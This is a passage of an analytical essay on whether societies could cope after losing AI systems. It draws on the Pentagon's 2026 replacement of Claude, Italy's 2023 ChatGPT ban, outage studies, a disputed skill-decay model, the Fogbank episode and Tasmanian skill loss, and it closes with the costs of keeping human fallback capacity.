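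They also propose watching whether AI's own advice gets worse as the knowledge behind it shrinks. That would test their simplified version of the model but not the original, in which AI's accuracy never changes. Tracking what people do with the effort AI saves them would be a better test of both versions. If doctors use it to investigate harder cases and publish what they find, medical knowledge could grow even as they put less effort into routine diagnoses.

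## What happened when AI was taken away

Some people have already had to manage without a particular AI system, which provides evidence beyond the predictions of mathematical models. Governments have ordered systems out of use, and technical faults have cut workers off in the middle of a shift. How much we can learn from each case depends on what people lost, how long they were without it, and what they used instead.

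The most important case so far began on 27 February 2026, when President Donald Trump told US government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company six months to hand over its Pentagon work to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). Anthropic had insisted on contract terms barring the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had lost its court challenge by two votes to one.

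### How the Pentagon used Claude

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to pass the Pentagon's security checks for classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. For over a year the military had few other AI systems to use on those networks. *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026) reported in March that until recently Anthropic had provided the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud.

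Much of the work seems to have been reading and summarising. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It ran on top of existing software and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

But Claude had also become part of systems that commanders used in operations. Reuters journalists reported in Air Force Times that the Maven Smart System contained many prompts and automated tasks built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Maven, which belongs to the American software company Palantir, supplies armed forces with intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. The military had used Claude in the conflict with Iran and kept using it after the order to stop.

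The same report describes AI tools as "essential" to the US military. Removing one company's AI cannot show whether the military depends on AI in the sense used here, but it could show how much trouble the first step towards doing without AI would cause.

### Back to Excel

The first accounts were gloomy. An official told Reuters that staff who would previously have asked Claude to search large sets of data were now doing some of that work by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Programmers faced losing Claude Code and the agents they had built to sift through data. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, two to three times as long as the order allowed. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron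 Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's work on data and AI, predicted on 17 March that the military would need over a month just to begin giving up the Anthropic products it was using in Iran.

A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were still using it to automate their work. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Their reluctance to give Claude up doesn't show that they were unable to work without it. If they had believed that an essential service was about to fail, delaying the replacement would have made little sense.

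The Excel story is the most useful detail in these accounts because it shows that people could do some of the work with no AI at all. This is unsurprising, since Claude had been on classified networks for less than a year and a half and most of the staff had presumably learned their jobs before it arrived. The official gave no figures, so we don't know how many searches people did by hand, how much longer those searches took, or how many they stopped doing.

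### Faster than expected, but late

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence for research and engineering, told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The six months had already run out, on 27 August counting from the order or on 3 September counting from the formal designation of Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk". Michael's figure is vague, because 90% of systems could be a very different amount from 90% of users or of daily queries. The remaining 10% may also be the hardest to move, since organisations often leave the hardest part until last.

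A month later, on 11 October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in a television interview that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* that the new models came from OpenAI, Google and xAI, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. If so, the removal took at most seven and a half months, which was longer than the order allowed but much shorter than Saunders's estimate for certifying a single replacement. Perhaps Saunders was too pessimistic, or perhaps the Pentagon sped up its approvals. If it did so by testing less, errors may show up later.

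The date of Maven's changeover is harder to establish. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". But in early June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems. Both can be right if Maven was ahead of the other systems, or if it changed over soon after those tests. Stanley's statement in March makes a date before mid-April unlikely, and "months ago" suggests the move was complete by about July.

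Whether Palantir finished replacing Maven's model in April or July matters because Maven was probably one of the hardest systems to change. A source told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software as well as replace the model. If Palantir finished in April, even a deeply embedded model can be replaced within weeks. If it finished in July, the Pentagon spent more than four months using a model it had called a security risk because it had no replacement ready.

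### Was there really no effect?

Sankar also said that replacing Claude had had no operational impact. He would know, but he also had good reasons to say so. Palantir holds Maven-related contracts potentially worth more than $1 billion, and it would be awkward to admit that a system for choosing targets had got worse. The company also benefits if customers believe that changing models is easy. Sankar said in the same interview that being able to choose and switch models had been driving Palantir's commercial growth. Constantin (2026), in *Palantir CTO says he doesn't regret working with Anthropic*, adds that Palantir has worked hard since the dispute to make such switches safe. Palantir still works with Anthropic, so it had little to gain by taking sides.

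Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, so he had an interest in the matter. He told reporters that the move had "been great", that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that they found xAI's Grok far faster than either. In March an IT contractor had told Reuters nearly the opposite, calling Claude the best model and complaining that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The contractor was speaking for people who were about to lose a tool they liked. The models had also changed in the six months between the two statements, so both may have been fair when they were made.

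Another official, who pays for Claude at home, told Vincent that 20 minutes with it could produce as much as four hours on government systems. The quality of the replacement models doesn't seem to be the main cause of this difference. The official complained that they couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal for unclassified work, or use it inside an email inbox. Those limits would have been just as annoying if the portal had run Claude. The portal had also only just gained a wider choice of models, with Grok and ChatGPT arriving on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

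Kahn raised a subtler problem with the claim of "no operational impact". Every model makes its own kinds of mistake, and people who have used one for months learn which of its answers need a second look. After a switch, they may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. The resulting harm could go unnoticed for a long time, and outsiders can't check for it because Maven's work is secret. Sankar's claim is believable if it means that no operation had to stop, but much less convincing if it means that the work was as good throughout.

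### One AI for another

The Pentagon as a whole never had to work without AI. It had months of notice, kept Claude running while it prepared the alternatives, and ended up with several models instead of one. Kaminov's test, read literally, removes only the most capable systems, so the Pentagon might well pass it. The criterion used here is whether its staff and simpler tools could manage without any models. Nobody measured that, so the case is evidence about dependence on a supplier rather than on AI in general.

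The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is fairly reassuring evidence about suppliers. The Pentagon had relied on a single model for its classified work, and it replaced that model within months because rivals wanted the business. The case also counts against the earlier claim that a customer who depends on a service must accept the supplier's conditions, since the Pentagon refused Anthropic's conditions and left. But the Pentagon is an unusually powerful customer. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks. A hospital that fell out with its supplier could not expect so much attention.

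Michael's conclusion fits the supplier view. He called it a mistake to have relied on one model, whatever the merits of the dispute, because the same thing could have happened if that model had fallen behind its rivals. Having several models helps most when they don't share a weakness.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was relying more on Maven itself. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reported that the platform had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems the military had used to analyse data. It may now be easier to change the model inside Maven than to do without Maven. If the older systems are gone and the people who ran them have moved on, the Pentagon has shifted some of its dependence from an AI company to a software company.

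Sankar also said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. At 40 hours a week, the older method took 4,000 hours of work, a thousand times as much. A company that sells the software has reason to choose a flattering example. But if the figures are roughly right and a headquarters keeps one planner where it used to have 50, that planner would need nearly two years to prepare one day of strikes without any AI. Switching from Claude to ChatGPT would not reveal this problem, because the planner would still have a working model.

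### The models that vanished in June

A second government order affected Anthropic's customers in June 2026. The Trump administration, citing national security, told the company to block foreigners' access to its latest models, and Anthropic withdrew two of its most powerful ones in response, according to *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (The Irish Times, 2026). *Trump ban on AI access to foreign users* (Alencar, 2026) also attributes the suspension to the order.

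Britain asked for an exemption. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reports that White House officials gave the request "zero chance" and describes growing fears in Britain of an American "kill switch" for AI. So the risk that Washington might cut off a friendly country is no longer hypothetical. The order took effect through a private company, which had to obey it however good its relations with British customers were.

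The June order was a mild test of dependence, though, since it covered only one company's newest models. Hardly anyone can have dismissed staff or closed an old process because of a model that had just appeared, and customers who lost it could go back to what they had been using shortly before. The same order would do more damage if it came several years after a model's release or covered every American supplier.

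### Four weeks without ChatGPT

Economists have measured the effects of an earlier ban. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The company blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later. Programmers in neighbouring countries kept their access, which made the ban a natural experiment. If output fell in Italy but not elsewhere in Europe, the ban was probably the reason.

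Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries before and after Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023. They tracked over 8,000 people who published code on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for getting round internet restrictions. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that people adapted quickly, but that finding a way round the ban took time away from their work.

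A fall of one half is hard to believe, because ChatGPT was only four months old. If a third of these programmers had been using it and produced about a third of the code, total output could have fallen by at most a third, even if all those users had stopped work. There may well be a real effect, but two days of data can easily exaggerate it.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) got quite different results in a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which covered over 36,000 users and separated programmers by experience. Experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks during the first days of the ban, while less experienced ones produced more and better code than before. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) takes this to suggest that ChatGPT had been holding the beginners back. That is plausible for 2023, when the chatbot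 made many mistakes and a beginner might spend an afternoon trying to repair code that an expert would have thrown away, but it is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

The result for beginners may not even be right for 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) used the same ban to study 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal, and estimated that access to ChatGPT had raised productivity by 6.4%. Beginners were among those who gained. The studies differ in whom they included and how they measured output, and either difference might explain the disagreement. Both rely on public GitHub activity, which leaves out the code that most companies keep private.

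None of the estimates suggests that Italian programmers were unable to work. At most, their output fell sharply for two days. But they had used ChatGPT for only a few months and had learned to program without it. The ban also did not cover GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, and programmers could still reach ChatGPT by connecting through another country. If all coding models disappeared from Italy today, when AI writes much of the code at many companies, output would probably fall further and for longer, though no one knows by how much.

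### When the assistant goes down in mid-shift

An outage can be a better test of unaided skill than a ban, because nobody chooses when it happens and workers with a customer waiting have little time to find a substitute. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) used outages this way in *Generative AI at Work*, a study of people who answered questions by text chat for a software company. An AI assistant suggested replies, which the workers could use, edit or ignore.

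*Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review that summarises an early version of the study, reports 5,179 workers. Newer and less skilled workers gained most from the assistant, and the best gained little. The assistant was trained on past conversations, including those of the company's best workers, so it could pass their methods on to beginners.

When the assistant stopped working, people who had been using it still dealt with customers faster than they had before they got it. The advantage was greater for those who had used it longer and followed its suggestions more closely. They seem to have learned from using it, because if it had merely done their thinking for them, the heaviest users should have had the most trouble without it. Workers also improve with ordinary experience, but the company introduced the assistant to different people at different times, so the researchers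 could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

This is the opposite of what the Polish colonoscopy study found. One possible reason is that many of the support workers were new and still learning the job, whereas the Polish doctors had nearly 28 years of experience and so had more skill to lose. The tools also differed. A support worker reads a suggested reply, decides whether to send it and sees what the customer says next. A doctor whose software marks a growth on the screen sees where it is but learns little about how to find the next one. If this explanation is right, organisations could choose AI tools partly by whether people get better at the job while using them.

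The outages were too short for skills to fade or a backlog to build up, so they do not show that the workers could have managed indefinitely without the assistant. The company had also kept its workers, and a person handled every conversation even when the assistant was running. A company that had replaced most of its workers with a chatbot would have fared much worse when the chatbot failed.

The effect of losing an AI assistant also depends on what it had been adding. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a large field experiment on customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that an AI assistant shortened conversations and raised customers' ratings, but did not reduce the number of customers who had to come back for more help. Losing that assistant would make the service slower and less pleasant, but apparently no worse at solving people's problems. Ratings rose most for the workers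 who had the lowest ratings beforehand, so those workers would probably have the most to lose unless they had also learned from the assistant. The experiment left for later research whether workers learned from the assistant or lost skills by using it.

### What the complaints don't count

On 3 September 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed at the same time. Figures on such outages come largely from trackers that count complaints, which may be a poor guide to what happens when several suppliers go down together. A thousand complaints could come from students with essays due, while a hospital that was reading scans late might complain only to its supplier.

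Hospitals, power companies and government offices could collect better figures themselves. During an outage, a radiology department could record how many urgent scans it read on time, how many readings it later had to correct, and whether it used another model, then compare the results with those from an ordinary day. This would take little extra work because the outage happens anyway, and an outage catches people unprepared, unlike a planned exercise. But if the department got through a two-hour outage by letting everything wait, it would learn that its work can wait two hours, but little about its fallback capacity. Even a hundred short outages would not show how it would cope with a long one, because staff can clear the backlog in between.

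### The withdrawal nobody has lived through

In all of these cases the loss was short, or other AI was within reach, or people were still doing most of the work. No society has yet lost every strong model for months, in several sectors at once, after organisations had cut the staff who could work without them. Such an event may never happen, partly because of open-weight models. But it is the event that people who fear for civilisation have in mind, and we cannot predict how it would go from a calm changeover at the Pentagon or two bad days in Italy.

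The separate pieces of evidence can't be added together. Even if a hospital could manage without its radiology AI, a software company without its coding agents, and a power company without its AI forecasts, they might be in serious trouble if all three lost AI on the same day. The hospital's records system might fail, for example, while its software supplier was struggling with its own work.

The closest recent example of disruption across many sectors came from a faulty software update, not the loss of AI. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but many of the computers could not start up to receive the corrected version and had to be repaired in person, one at a time. An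 ordinary technician could do the repair in minutes. Enough people understood the problem, but there were too few to reach all the computers at once, and Delta Air Lines was still cancelling flights several days later.

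## Can lost capacity be rebuilt?

The technicians who repaired the computers in the CrowdStrike outage already knew how. If they had first had to learn, airlines might have gone on cancelling flights for months. A function depends on AI, by the criterion used here, only if people cannot restore it within the tolerable time, so the speed of relearning can determine whether a society is dependent. If radiologists could recover their skill in a weekend, losing their AI would be an inconvenience, but if recovery took a generation, a few years of careless delegation could do lasting harm.

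The argument that AI dependency threatens civilisation has four steps, the last of which is that recovery would be slow. Those who see AI as one more tool tend to assume that people would relearn the old skills if they needed them. The question matters less to those who worry about AI suppliers, since nobody has to relearn anything while a backup model is working.

### How much practice keeps a skill alive

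Three engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea, Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han, made a mathematical case for slow recovery in March 2026. Their model, in *The enrichment paradox*, follows two quantities. Human capability, H, runs from 0 (no skill) to 1 (full skill). Delegation, D, is the share of the work that people hand to AI. Capability changes at this rate:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

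The first part is learning. People learn at a rate α, but only from the share of the work they still do themselves, 1 − D. H appears because people build new skill on the skill they have, and 1 − H slows learning as they approach mastery. The small number ε, usually 0.01, lets people with no skill start learning slowly. The second part is forgetting, which happens at a rate β and increases with delegation.

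Suppose D stays fixed, and ignore ε. Capability settles where learning and forgetting balance:

αH(1 − H)(1 − D) = βHD

Either H is zero, or we can divide both sides by H and rearrange:

H = 1 − βD / (α(1 − D))

This is above zero only if α(1 − D) is greater than βD, so capability survives only if people do more than β/(α + β) of the work themselves. The researchers estimated α at 0.013 and β at 0.004 from international school tests, which makes the minimum share 0.004/0.017, or about 24%.

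| Share of the work people do themselves | Where capability settles |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.54 |
| 30% | 0.28 |
| 25% | 0.08 |
| 20% | 0 |

The early steps down this table cause a fairly small loss of skill, and the later ones cause a larger loss. An organisation that had delegated half its work and lost only a modest amount of skill might wrongly expect a similar loss from delegating the next quarter of its work.

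### A threshold at 0.85

In the full model, people choose how much to delegate. They delegate more when AI's capability, K, is greater than their own, and when others around them are delegating. Delegation can reinforce itself, because people who delegate lose skill, which widens the gap between them and the AI and gives them more reason to delegate.

The researchers simulated 100 people for 200 steps at many values of K, where 1 means AI is as good as a human expert. When K was below 0.80, average capability stayed above 0.80. It ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85 and at 0.16 when K was 0.90, and almost none was left when K was 0.95. They put the threshold at about 0.85 and call the collapse an "enrichment paradox", after an ecological result in which giving prey more food can destabilise both the prey and their predators.

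They also conclude that the collapse is nearly irreversible. Once H is close to zero, learning depends on the tiny ε, so they expect that a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover.

The paper's own equation does not support that conclusion. At the rates used in its simulations (α = 0.05 and β = 0.03), people who start from nothing and do all the work themselves reach half of full capability after about 92 steps. The paper puts this at about 2,000 steps in its supplement and 78 in its main text. Falling from full capability to 1% of it takes about 154 steps even if people delegate everything, so regaining half of their capability would take less time than losing nearly all of it.

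The rates from the school tests, which appear to be yearly, imply slower recovery and much slower loss. People starting from nothing would need about 350 years to reach half capability, and they would take more than a thousand years to forget 99% of what they knew. After a decade of complete delegation, pupils would lose about 4% of their capability and need roughly eight years to regain it.

### One day a week without AI

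The researchers also simulated a rule that made people do a fixed share of their tasks without AI, with K at 0.9.

| Compulsory practice | Capability at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The researchers emphasise the 20% rule, equivalent to one day in a five-day week, because it preserves 92% more capability than no rule. But so little capability remains without the rule that a 92% improvement still leaves people with little. The researchers treat 0.5 as the level at which a society is resilient, and people in their simulation reach it only by practising two days a week, which would be expensive.

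AI failures have a similar effect because they force people to practise. When AI was unavailable in a quarter of the simulation's steps, capability ended at 0.346, compared with 0.127 when AI was always available. The sizes of these effects depend on rates of learning and forgetting that the researchers chose and did not measure in any real workforce.

### Sweden's vanishing mathematics

Even the model's rates of forgetting, which the researchers consider supported by evidence, rest on very little. They took a single result from each of several studies of skill, such as the fall in detection at the Polish clinics, and calculated the rate that would produce it. One rate can always reproduce one result, so the match doesn't test the equation. At the calculated rates, the Polish doctors would lose 96% of their skill in three years, and pilots would lose 7%.

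Two of the results do not measure loss. The researchers treat a 38% failure rate on certain tasks in a study of pilots as a 38% fall in average capability, assuming that nearly every pilot would once have passed. They also convert a correlation between GPS use and poorer spatial memory into a 30% decline in navigation ability.

A larger test used mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The model accounts for about 95% of the variation in 102 scores, apparently with only three parameters. But much of that variation is the gap between high-scoring and low-scoring countries, and the equation requires a starting score for each country, which already contains most of that gap. The three parameters don't seem to include those 15 starting scores.

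Internet adoption is also a poor measure of how much mathematics pupils delegate. It reached 97% in Sweden in 2022, but if Swedish pupils did only 3% of their own mathematics, they would be far below the 24% minimum and their ability would be declining towards zero over centuries. Curricula and school populations changed during those years too, and the pandemic began. Across the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries that runs the tests, the average score fell by 28 points, 17 of them between 2018 and 2022. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis cannot show what caused the fall.

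The threshold depends on how skilled people are at the start and how much they already delegate. In the main simulation, people start with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate a tenth of their work. In a version without random variation, people who start at 0.95 and delegate only 2% of their work keep nearly all their skill at any K below 1. The researchers attribute the lower threshold in the main simulation to random variation, but the less favourable start probably contributes. A profession that was highly skilled when AI arrived might therefore be much safer than the figure of 0.85 suggests.

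The model contains no direct evidence about recovery. The researchers write that Turkish pupils who had delegated completely to a chatbot showed "persistent deficits", but nobody retested those pupils.

The model also leaves out most of what people would use to recover, including archives, teachers and AI tutors. An average capability of 0.01 could mean that everyone remembers 1% of the job, or that one person in a hundred can do all of it. In the second case, those who can do the job could start teaching the others immediately. The researchers partly acknowledge this when they raise ε to 0.25, a value they associate with what individuals remember, and recovery takes 28 steps instead of 78. They recommend training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships to keep ε high, which is sensible advice whether or not the threshold exists.

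### What should be visible by now?

The researchers measured real AI systems by dividing their scores on four tests by those of human experts and averaging the results. The tests covered general academic knowledge, short programming exercises, the US medical licensing exam and the American bar exam. GPT-3.5 scored 0.57, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.86, just over the threshold. GPT-4's score would fall to 0.83 if a more sceptical estimate of its bar exam result is right. A model from April 2025 scored 0.96.

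The tests were already old, and the researchers capped each ratio at 1, so the measure can capture little of the progress AI has made since. It is also weak evidence of how much work people have delegated to AI, because a chatbot can pass the bar exam without taking over any lawyer's work.

Still, if we accept the measure, AI crossed the threshold almost four years ago, so some loss of skill should already be visible. By the researchers' figures, medicine crossed first and programming followed in 2024, so doctors should have begun to lose their unaided skill before programmers did. Yet people seem to have delegated most to AI in programming, and the evidence of skill loss in medicine is still mainly the disputed result from Poland.

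This does not refute the model, because a step in its simulations has no fixed length. If a step is a week, the 200 steps that began with GPT-4 end in January 2027, and the collapse should be nearly complete. If a step is a year, they end in 2223. The model is not yet much use as a warning, because it is compatible with both timelines.

Researchers could check whether skill loss has a threshold by testing the same professionals without AI every year. A sudden drop across a profession would support a threshold, while a slow decline would suggest ordinary forgetting. Researchers could also take AI away from some of those who had declined most and measure how far and how fast their skill returned.

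### People who once knew

In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in which he memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and then timed himself relearning them. After a day he needed about a third less time than at first, and after a month about a fifth less. He called the difference "savings". People who can no longer do a task can therefore still retain something that helps them relearn it.

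At a saving of one fifth, a radiologist who trained for five years would still need four to relearn the job. But meaningless syllables are about the easiest thing to forget, and people usually keep more of what they have understood and used for years. In 1984 Harry Bahrick published tests of more than 700 people who had learned Spanish at school up to 50 years earlier. They forgot a lot in the first three to six years, but much of what they still knew after that lasted about another 25 years, although most of them had hardly used it.

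Bahrick's result casts doubt on the Korean model's assumption that people who delegate everything keep forgetting at the same percentage rate until nothing is left. If forgetting levels off, former experts never lose nearly all their ability, and the part of the model where loss is nearly irreversible would not apply to them. It might still apply to a profession whose experts had died and whose newcomers had never learned the skills.

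Retired experts are therefore probably the fastest source of recovery, and they can also teach. Neither experiment shows how fast that recovery would be. Recognising a Spanish word is much simpler than reading an urgent scan safely, and a radiologist who retired ten years ago would also have to learn the new equipment. The supply of retired experts also shrinks every year. If a hospital stopped training people to work without AI, and radiologists retired at 65 and were willing to come back until 75, the last one with that training would be available for only ten years after retiring.

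### Relearning how to make Fogbank

Documents can outlast the experts but may omit essential knowledge. The American government had this problem with Fogbank, a secret material used in the W76, a nuclear warhead for submarine missiles. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the government made Fogbank in the 1980s and kept few records of the process. It stopped production in the 1990s and dismantled everything except a small pilot plant. By 2000, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) needed more Fogbank to refurbish old warheads, almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left.

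The NNSA saw the danger and made a good plan, but carried it out badly. The plan was to build a new plant early enough to allow two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider an easier material as a substitute. The new plant opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules. The agency moved money away from the pilot plant in 2003 and restored some of it in 2004. It dropped the substitute at the start because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having made it before, and because the Navy preferred a material that had passed nuclear tests. An earlier warhead programme had already taught the agency that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

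In March 2007 the NNSA found problems in finished batches. An emergency effort named "Code Blue" did not solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came in September 2008, a year late. The GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, of which $22 million went to fixing production, $23 million to developing the substitute after all, and $24 million to keeping the assembly plant on stand-by, including keeping its technicians in practice.

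The NNSA disputed part of this account in a statement included in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It denied that it had forgotten the recipe and described the trouble as normal for any new plant making a complex material. It admitted, however, that losing experienced staff had made the job harder. The NNSA had an obvious reason to play the problem down, but the two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because an organisation can have a recipe and still be unable to follow it.

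"Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained" (2009), an article in a Los Alamos National Laboratory journal, traced the trouble to an impurity that the original process had depended on without anyone realising it. Modern purification removed it. Better records alone would not have solved this, because the original workers could not write down something they did not know. The people who recovered the process came to understand it better than its inventors had, and the NNSA describes the new Fogbank as at least as good as the old.

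Fogbank was being made successfully by spring 2008, about eight years after the programme began. Most of that time went on planning and building. Once the plant was running, relearning took roughly two years, about what the NNSA had originally estimated. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* treats the episode as evidence that existing programmes can keep the weapons reliable, and it is also fairly encouraging evidence that lost capacity can be recovered. But the agency had money, a pilot plant and old warheads that the Navy could keep in service for another year, whereas emergency medicine has no similar reserve to rely on while skills are relearned.

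### What the accountants had to work with

The accounting firm took about as long as the Fogbank plant to recover a much easier skill. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe how the accountants handled simple cases by working backwards from the old program's files. For harder cases, the accountants solved examples together in workshops and paid the vendor's consultants. They then wrote their own manuals so that next time the knowledge would not be held by just one person.

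The firm used both documents and people to recover, so it is hard to tell how much it could have recovered with only one of them. The old files seem to have been useful mainly to people who already knew some accounting.

One accountant had forgotten the work and another had never done it by hand, so the case could have tested whether relearning is faster than learning for the first time, but neither paper compares how quickly the two improved. The evidence of recovery comes from interviews, not skill tests, and only three interviewees in the earlier study had used both the old program and its replacement. The firm also tried to automate some of the repetitive work again, so its staff may never have had to regain all their skills.

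### The disputed case of Tasmania

If no experts or documents remain, people have to reinvent a skill. Aboriginal Tasmania is the best-known possible example of a society that lost skills and did not regain them. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that its people then gradually lost complex technologies, probably including bone tools, fitted winter clothing and fishing spears. At one site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. After that, bone tools disappeared. Fish bones also disappeared about 3,800 years ago, and the islanders did not eat fish when Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century.

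Henrich explains the losses by the number of people who could learn from one another. In his model, each person tries to copy the most skilled member of the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by luck or experiment, and a larger group has a better chance of producing one of those. If *a* is how far a typical copy falls short, *b* is how much copies vary and *N* is the number of learners, average skill changes in each generation by

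*b*(ln *N* + 0.577) − *a*

With *b* = 1 and *a* = 7, a difficult skill improves by about 0.49 per generation among 1,000 learners and declines by about 0.43 among 400. It holds steady with about 616 learners, while a simpler skill, with *a* = 5, needs only about 83 to hold steady. These numbers are invented, but they show how a group could keep its simple skills and lose its difficult ones without anyone becoming less able or trying less hard. If this is right, a profession that shrank because of AI could lose its most difficult methods even if the remaining members practised every day.

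Many archaeologists doubt this theory. Vaesen, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, objects that the model makes strong assumptions about how skill varies among learners and how selectively they choose whom to copy. If people mostly learn from their parents, for example, the size of the whole population matters much less. Others think Tasmanians gave up some tools because a warmer climate or better food sources made them unnecessary. Defenders of the theory point to laboratory experiments in which larger groups were better at preserving complicated skills.

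The islanders may never have fished. Henrich reports a suggestion that the old fish bones came from the stomachs of seals. He replies that his argument does not depend on whether they fished, because never developing fishing would be just as puzzling as losing it.

Tasmania is weak evidence that societies lose skills by accident, and weaker evidence about AI. Its people lived there for thousands of years after rising seas cut them off from the mainland, so any skills they lost do not seem to have been essential. They also had no writing and no outside contact, whereas a country that lost its radiologists could send students abroad to train. The closest modern equivalent to rebuilding from nothing might be a large program that AI wrote and no person ever studied, but people would still have the code.

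### Counting the teachers

The Korean model may at least be right that a society with very little skill left rebuilds slowly at first, because it has few teachers. The region with five hospitals had 20 radiologists and needed 50 to read its urgent scans without AI. Suppose each radiologist can train one newcomer every five years while still reading scans. The region would have 40 after five years and 80 after ten. If it had waited until only two were left, it would have four after five years and 32 after 20, and would not pass 50 until the twenty-fifth year.

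AI tutors might speed up retraining a great deal. If a tutor running on the hospitals' own computers let each radiologist train three newcomers at once, the region would go from 20 radiologists to 80 in five years, and even a region starting with two would have more than 50 within 15 years.

But an urgent scan can wait only hours. Even the fastest of these recoveries would come far too late to prevent harm in such work, though its speed would determine how long the harm lasted. At first, only people who could start within hours would help, which means the staff already at work and perhaps a few recent retirees. A function that can wait two years, such as refurbishing a warhead, can rely on relearning, provided that somebody has kept the records and a pilot plant.

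## What it costs to keep the ability to work without AI

A hospital whose urgent scans can wait only hours must have its fallback capacity ready before it loses its AI, so it pays for that capacity every year, including years when the AI works well.

People who hold the three views would spend the money differently. Writers who think dependence endangers civilisation want to preserve human ability. Kaminov, for example, wants professionals in critical fields to show periodically that they can work without AI, and students to form their own argument or diagnosis before AI helps them. People who regard AI as one more tool would let most skills go, but if they take their comparison with electricity seriously, they should want the equivalent of backup generators for a few essential services. People who worry about suppliers would buy a second model.

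| Remedy | What it preserves | What it costs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular unaided practice | The skills of current staff | Working time | Having enough staff |
| Exercises with AI switched off | Knowledge of where the service would fail | Delays, and extra staff on stand-by | Most of the practice people need |
| Readable records | Procedures and the reasons for them | Time to write and test them | People who can use them |
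| Protected training posts | A next generation able to do the work | Wages and experts' time | Any help in the first few years |
| Spare suppliers | Access to AI | A second contract or local computers | Human ability |

Unlike a cap on AI's accuracy, none of these makes the AI worse.

Keeping records is probably the cheapest way to preserve knowledge people could use without AI, because AI can draft them while it does the work. Testing whether the records are good enough is harder. A software team could do this by giving them to a programmer who has never seen the system and asking for a small repair without AI.

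Training posts cost more, though perhaps less than expected. Suppose a region needs 40 radiologists, who train for five years and then work for 30. It has to replace four every three years, so it needs about seven trainees at any time. But a hospital may pay to train someone who then leaves for a neighbouring hospital that trained nobody. A region could address this by making all its hospitals share the cost.

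### One task in five, or one day in five

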